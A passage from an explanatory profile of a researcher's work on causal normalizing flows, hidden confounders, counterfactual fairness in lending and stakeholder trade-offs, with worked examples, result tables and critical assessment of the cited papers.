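The direction in which the researchers build the network also matters. A network that maps hidden values to data can skip intermediate causal steps. In the example, it can compute *x₃* as 6*u₁* + 3*u₂* + *u₃*, which no longer shows that *u₁* affects *x₃* only through *x₂*. Such a network needs at least as many layers as the longest of the shortest causal paths between variables. A network that maps data to hidden values needs only one layer to respect the whole graph, and this design also performed best in the team's tests.

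But different equations could fit the same data, as Karimi, Valera and colleagues had proved in 2020. Javaloy and colleagues avoided this problem by making stronger assumptions, requiring smooth, reversible equations, no feedback loops and no hidden confounders. Under these conditions, an earlier theorem implies that any two flows that match the data perfectly and follow the correct causal order can differ only in how they label each hidden value, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do with temperature. A person who ranks high among people in one set of circumstances would therefore also rank high among people in another. This rules out the reversed dial in the 2020 proof, but real people may not keep the same rank when their circumstances change.

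### What the flows achieved

The team compared their flow with two earlier models on three artificial systems whose true equations they knew. CAREFL is also a flow but uses only the causal order, while VACA uses the causal graph with a different kind of network. The table shows the typical error in counterfactual answers, averaged over five runs.

| System | Causal flow | CAREFL | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|
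| 3 variables | 0.13 | 0.17 | 4.19 |
| 4 variables | 0.12 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 9 variables | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The new flow's advantage over CAREFL was small in the first two systems and large in the third, although both flows fitted the observed data about equally well in all three. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee good causal answers. The new flow also trained much faster than VACA.

The second test was again about fairness and used the German credit data. A classifier is counterfactually fair with respect to sex if it would make the same decision about a person had that person's sex been different, along with everything it affects. When the team left sex out of the data, one type of classifier still had an unfairness score of 2.78, where zero is ideal. When they instead trained it on the flow's hidden values, without the one for sex, unfairness fell to 0.00 and accuracy fell from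 71.0% to 69.75%.

The same flow supplied the classifier's inputs and the counterfactuals for checking it, and changing a person's sex in the flow doesn't change the other hidden values. The score therefore had to be zero, whether or not the flow had learned the true causes. The accuracy figure is more informative, because it suggests that removing the influence of sex need not reduce accuracy much.

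The paper was among the small share of accepted papers chosen for an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2023. *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026) uses the software library from this work and extends the approach to records with missing entries.

### Using proxies for hidden confounders

Hidden confounders remained a problem. If a bank does not record family wealth, for example, a flow will attribute some of that wealth's effect on savings to income. *DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025), which Valera co-wrote and NeurIPS selected as a spotlight, addressed this with proxy variables, which are recorded variables that carry information about unrecorded ones. The value of the parents' home can serve as a proxy for family wealth.

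A simplified case shows why proxies help. Suppose income is the sum of family wealth and an unrelated part, each with a variance of 1, and savings are 0.3 × income + 0.5 × wealth, so the true effect of income on savings is 0.3. An analyst without data on wealth would estimate that effect by dividing the covariance of income and savings (1.1) by the variance of income (2), which gives 0.55.

Now add two proxies, each equal to wealth plus its own unrelated error with a variance of 1. Adjusting for one of them lowers the estimate only to 0.47, because the error obscures part of wealth. With both, the analyst can separate wealth from the errors. The errors are unrelated, so anything the proxies have in common comes from wealth, and their covariance gives its variance, 1. Either proxy also reveals the covariance of wealth with income, 1, and with savings, 0.8. If *a* is the effect of income and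 *b* the effect of wealth, then

2*a* + *b* = 1.1

*a* + *b* = 0.8

The solution is *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, the true values, although nobody has measured wealth.

DeCaFlow applies the idea to relationships that may be nonlinear. Almodóvar and colleagues describe it as a combination of a causal flow and variational inference, a technique for estimating hidden variables. One part of the model infers likely values of the confounders from each record, and the flow treats them as additional causes.

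Some causal questions cannot be answered even with unlimited data. A question is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one answer. For questions about interventions, such as the average effect of raising everyone's income, researchers can often check this with do-calculus, a set of rules for reading a causal graph. For example, an effect may be identifiable because a recorded variable blocks the confounder's influence. Almodóvar and colleagues proved that one trained DeCaFlow model gives correct estimates for every question that do-calculus can identify, and for some others if suitable proxies exist. They also proved that a counterfactual question about an individual is identifiable whenever the corresponding question about an intervention is. Both proofs assume an ideally trained model. The model will also produce numbers for questions the proofs don't cover, but there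 is no reason to trust those numbers.

The largest test used Ecoli70, a benchmark based on a network of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. It had three independent hidden confounders, tens of observed variables and hundreds of causal questions. Almodóvar and colleagues reported that DeCaFlow outperformed existing approaches on this test and in their other experiments. Its guarantees cover only continuous variables, so without further work they do not apply to many of the yes-or-no and categorical entries in credit records. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) gives the restriction to continuous variables as a reason the model does not suit every problem.

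Testing a method on a few chosen systems can also make it look better than it is. Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) argued in *CausalProfiler* that such systems may happen to suit the method's assumptions, and built a tool that generates causal models at random.

Like the earlier flows, DeCaFlow depends on a correct causal graph, and an error in the graph can be hard to notice. If someone reverses the arrow between *x₁* and *x₂* in the three-variable example, a flow may fit the records just as well. But it would predict that setting *x₁* to 2 leaves *x₂* at 3 and *x₃* at 10, when the correct values are 5 and 16. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, but an experiment that changed *x₁* would. Javaloy and colleagues recommended checking their flows against experimental data before using them for decisions about people.

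## What does she think should change in how AI is developed?

Valera thinks the companies that own AI systems have had too much say over what counts as ethical AI. Her argument appears in a proposal to the European Research Council (ERC), summarized in *A society-aware approach for fair algorithms* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. She wrote that critics see technology owners' dominance over the design of ethical algorithms as a strategy for avoiding legally enforceable restrictions. She called for a move from "owner-centered" to "society-centered" design, in which everyone with an interest in an algorithm agrees on it.

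Her route to agreement is mathematical. Each stakeholder gets a goal that a computer can measure, and the designers pursue all the goals together.

| Stakeholder | Example in the proposal | Measure in her later work on lending |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, such as technology companies | Profit | Expected interest minus losses from defaults |
| People the algorithm affects | Access to information | Average benefit or harm from the bank's decisions |
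| Regulators | Less polarisation in society | How those benefits differ between groups |

Valera made the same case in a lecture on 21 November 2025. In the abstract, published in I2SC's *Society-centered AI* (2025), she wrote that research on fairness had made "wrong assumptions", and that most of the questions they had led to were still open and had become harder with generative AI. She did not list the assumptions there, but in two recent papers she and her co-authors rejected ideas her own earlier work relied on: that a decision is simply yes or no, and that fair predictions are enough for fair outcomes. She has also discussed fairness in a Saarland Informatics Campus podcast episode, *What is Fairness in Machine Learning*. She does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

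### The ERC project

The ERC funds her project, Society-Aware Machine Learning (SAML), through a Starting Grant from its 2021 call. Such grants are normally worth up to €1.5 million over five years. According to CORDIS's *Society-Aware Machine Learning*, the project's first reporting period began on 1 February 2023. It has three objectives:

- to build a framework that represents the goals of all stakeholders explicitly
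- to develop algorithms that leave every stakeholder better off
- to apply them to ethical problems, namely unfair decisions and the polarisation that recommendations on social media may cause

In her report on the period to 31 July 2025, Valera described extensive work on fairness but no results on polarisation.

Measuring what a stakeholder gains or loses requires knowing what a decision causes, so the project includes causal models such as DeCaFlow. Some effects take years to appear. For example, a customer who defaults on a loan looks riskier when they next apply, so lending decisions affect who can borrow later. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2024), by Miriam Rateike, Valera and Patrick Forré, is one of the nine publications that CORDIS lists for the project. Its method lets a designer specify a fair future state, then searches for the policy that reaches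 it with the greatest benefit to the owner. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which Valera wrote with Giovani Valdrighi and Marcos Raimundo, has the same aim but covers cases where nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) adapts algorithmic recourse to individuals, who can specify what they are able to change and which changes they prefer. Including this information can reveal that recourse is harder or less realistic for some social groups than for others.

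In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), Azime, Kanubala and colleagues tested ten open language models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Without examples to learn from, most of the models did worse than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Changing only how the data were written out affected both accuracy and fairness. Current models are far stronger than the ones tested.

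### Unfair terms for people who get a loan

A bank that approves a loan also sets its amount, duration and interest rate, and these terms can affect whether the customer repays. Many fairness studies group them with the applicant's own characteristics, such as income and savings, which obscures that the bank chose them. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) separated the loan terms from those characteristics. They asked whether men and women received different terms and what happened as a result.

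The researchers measured a total and a direct disparity. Suppose a bank lends five times an applicant's monthly salary, plus €1,000 if the applicant is a man. A woman who earns €2,000 gets €10,000. If a causal model estimates that she would have earned €2,400 as a man, she would have got 5 × 2,400 + 1,000 = €13,000, so the total disparity is €3,000. The direct disparity is €1,000, the extra amount she would get if the bank treated her as a man but her salary stayed at €2,000. The researchers then put the changed loan terms back into the model to see whether they would affect the outcome of the loan. They used the causal normalizing flows that Valera had developed with Javaloy and Sánchez-Martín, and extended them to follow a single causal path.

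Two of their four datasets cover American mortgage applications from 2017. In New York, women would typically have received about $29,000 more if the bank had treated them as men, and about $7,000 of that was direct. In Texas, the figures were about $19,000 and $3,000. The analysis assumes the bank chose the amount. If women asked for smaller loans, part of the gap reflects the applicants' choices.

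The mortgage data do not show who repaid, but the German credit data and the data from the lender Home Credit do. The table shows the estimated effect of swapping loan terms between men and women.

| Change | Typical loan amount | Defaulters who would have repaid | Repayers who would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German men get women's terms | −243 marks | 8% | 1% |
| German women get men's terms | +253 marks | 2% | 3.5% |
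| Home Credit men get women's terms | −6,660 rupees | 2.3% | 0% |
| Home Credit women get men's terms | +7,886 rupees | 0.24% | 0.30% |

Although women got smaller loans, Majumdar and colleagues concluded that the terms had potentially discriminated against men, because the larger loans seem to have pushed some men into default. The effect is small. About 70% of the people in the German data repaid their loans. If 100 men with that repayment rate were given women's terms, 2.4 who would have defaulted would repay, and 0.7 who would have repaid would default. That is a net gain of fewer than two repaid loans.

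The direct effect of sex in the Home Credit data is also less clear than the paper suggests. Majumdar and colleagues wrote that it gave women smaller loans and higher regular payments, but their figures show the opposite. If a woman had been a man, with her other characteristics unchanged, she would have been lent about 817 rupees less and paid about 716 rupees more per instalment.

The researchers simulated a remedy in which all men received women's loan terms. In the German data, the bank's loss given default, a standard measure of credit risk, fell by 19% for men, and the interest they could expect to pay fell by 21%. In the Home Credit data, the reductions were 1.5% and 7%. Deborah Kanubala, a co-author, told Cahalane in *Deborah D. Kanubala on Causal Fairness in Algorithmic Decisions* that the method could benefit both the bank and the applicants.

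The figures do not establish that. Smaller loans almost automatically reduce losses and interest, but they also give borrowers less money to use and cut the bank's income from interest. In the Home Credit data, expected interest fell by about 31,000 rupees and the loss by only about 8,400, so the bank might well be worse off.

All these estimates assume no hidden confounders. They also leave out discrimination at the approval stage when the data cover only people who got a loan. Because a bank controls its own terms, it could check the estimates by offering new terms to a small group of customers, as Majumdar and colleagues propose. Better data would help too. Kanubala said the team had reviewed many datasets and found only four suitable, because the others were incomplete or lacked important details such as interest rates.

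### Seeing the compromises before choosing one

When interests conflict, somebody has to choose a compromise. Valera's earlier methods, including the one for disparate mistreatment, set a limit on unfairness before training, when nobody yet knows what must be given up to meet it. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to predict outcomes first, then calculate which compromises are possible and let the stakeholders choose among them.

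Each lending rule gets two scores: the bank's expected profit, and a score from a "social planner", who represents the regulator and uses a theory of justice to judge how the benefits to applicants are distributed. Suppose rule A gives women an average benefit of 5 and men 9, while rule B gives both 4. An egalitarian planner prefers B because both groups benefit equally, while a Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the worst-off group and prefers A because that group gets 5 instead of 4.

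A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule improves one score without lowering the other. All such rules form the Pareto front, from which the stakeholders choose. In the German credit data, a bank with separate rules for each group could score well on the Rawlsian measure and keep about 98% of its maximum profit. Closing the gap completely cost it more than a quarter of that profit.

The team also compared fixed thresholds with random decisions. If a bank gains €20 on a repaid loan and loses €80 on a default, its most profitable rule is to lend when the probability of repayment is at least 80/(20 + 80) = 80%. The random version approves an applicant with probability

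1 / (1 + exp(−β(*h* − γ)))

where *h* is the predicted probability of repayment, γ is the midpoint and β controls how sharp the boundary is. With γ = 0.8 and β = 20, an applicant at 75% has a 27% chance of a loan, and one at 85% has a 73% chance. A very large β turns this back into a threshold.

Random decisions can give a bank more ways to trade off profit against the gap between groups. Suppose one rule earns the bank 100 with a gap of 10, and another earns 60 with a gap of 2. If the bank tossed a coin for each applicant to decide which rule to use, it would earn 80 on average, with a gap of at most 6. There may be no single threshold that does as well.

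Gupta and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets, two credit datasets (German Credit and Home Credit), and hospital records of patients with sepsis. The table shows the fraction of the gap between the worst and ideal results that each type of rule closed on new data, with an egalitarian planner. A value of 1 means the rule achieved the ideal result.

| Dataset | One threshold for all | One random rule for all | Separate thresholds | Separate random rules |
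|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Artificial hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Separate rules for each group made much more difference than randomness. But they are a form of disparate treatment, which Valera's 2015 method aimed to avoid, and they may be illegal. Randomness partly substituted for separate rules in three datasets, but adding it to the single rule made little or no difference in the other two. With a Rawlsian planner, randomness made very little difference in any dataset.

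The team's theory explains part of this pattern. With an egalitarian planner, randomness helps when the bank gains much more from a correct approval than it loses from a wrong one. In the team's tests on artificial credit data, randomness brought no improvement when the gain was no larger than the loss. The bank in the example above loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, so it probably would not benefit.

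As in "learning to decide", the drawback is that chance affects who gets a loan. Gupta and colleagues replied that institutions already use lotteries and tie-breaks, and that a bank could randomize only the most uncertain cases.

### Comparing goals in different units

Choosing from such a menu is hard when the goals have different units, such as euros of profit and a gap in approval rates. In *COPA*, Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025) proposed converting every score to a rank. An option has a cost rank of 0.18 if 18% of the options do better on cost, whatever the original unit.

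They demonstrated this on 2,148 language models from a public leaderboard, with low carbon emissions and high average performance as the goals. When both goals had equal weight, adding the scores selected a model in the top 1% for performance, but 87% of the models had lower emissions. Another common method selected a model with almost no emissions, but 91% of the models performed better. COPA selected a model in roughly the top 18% on both.

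Users can also decide how severely to penalise a bad result on one goal. Suppose option A has ranks of 0.02 and 0.40, and option B has 0.25 on both. A has the better average rank, at 0.21 against 0.25. Under the strictest setting, with equal weights, only the worst rank counts, so B is better, at 0.25 against 0.40. A regulator could also set a limit on unfairness first and then let the stakeholders use COPA to choose among the remaining options.

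But ranks don't show how large the differences are. One lending rule might rank far below another even though it costs applicants only a few euros more. The ranks also depend on which options are compared, so adding a hundred bad ones would make all the others look better. Javaloy and colleagues advise users to go back to the original values when assessing a single goal.

### Can numbers capture people's interests?

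These methods need somebody to express each stakeholder's interests as numbers, and in *First-See-Then-Design* the researchers chose the numbers themselves. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the people concerned might want something more complicated.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people without AI expertise to judge a credit rating system based on the German credit data. Each participant chose which characteristics to protect, matched them with definitions of fairness and set a limit on acceptable unfairness. Only two of the 20 characteristics, age and gender, are legally protected, but the participants considered many more. They used different definitions for different characteristics, sometimes preferred to design their own, and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Comparing two groups on one measure would miss much of this. The sample is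 too small to show how common each view is.

Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit organisation through which people make small loans to borrowers around the world. They found that participants saw the distribution of benefits as only part of fairness, so the researchers also considered whether a process is fair and whether it treats and represents people properly. The planner in *First-See-Then-Design* scores only outcomes, so two rules with the same outcomes would get the same score even if one treated applicants with contempt. No borrowers took part in the workshops, even though Kiva exists to serve them, so the study provides little evidence of what they would want.

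Valera's group has encountered a similar problem with the law. Kanubala told Cahalane that technical measures of intersectional discrimination, which involves a combination of characteristics such as race and sex, do not always match lawyers' understanding of it. She and Valera published a paper on the mismatch in 2025.

It is also unclear who would choose the compromise. Gupta and colleagues want stakeholders to decide together, but do not say what happens if the stakeholders disagree. The bank would normally hold the data and the model. Applicants' interests also count only through the planner's measure, and an egalitarian planner would give a perfect score to a rule that left both groups equally badly off.

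Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute the numbers or estimate them poorly. They recommend involving those affected and testing other values. When they assumed that women benefit more than men from a loan they repay, random rules still improved the menu, from 0.47 to 0.52 with one rule for everyone and from 0.92 to 0.97 with separate rules. They argue that the general pattern depends on relationships between the numbers, such as whether the bank's gains exceed its losses, rather than exact values.

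Javaloy and colleagues add that anyone who selects a model has already weighed its goals against each other, whether openly or not. This is a good reply to the objection that expressing people's interests as numbers distorts them, because a bank's ordinary threshold also assigns a weight to wrongly refusing someone. But it does not give applicants any power over the decision. A bank could examine every available compromise and still pick the most profitable one, unless a regulator prevented it.
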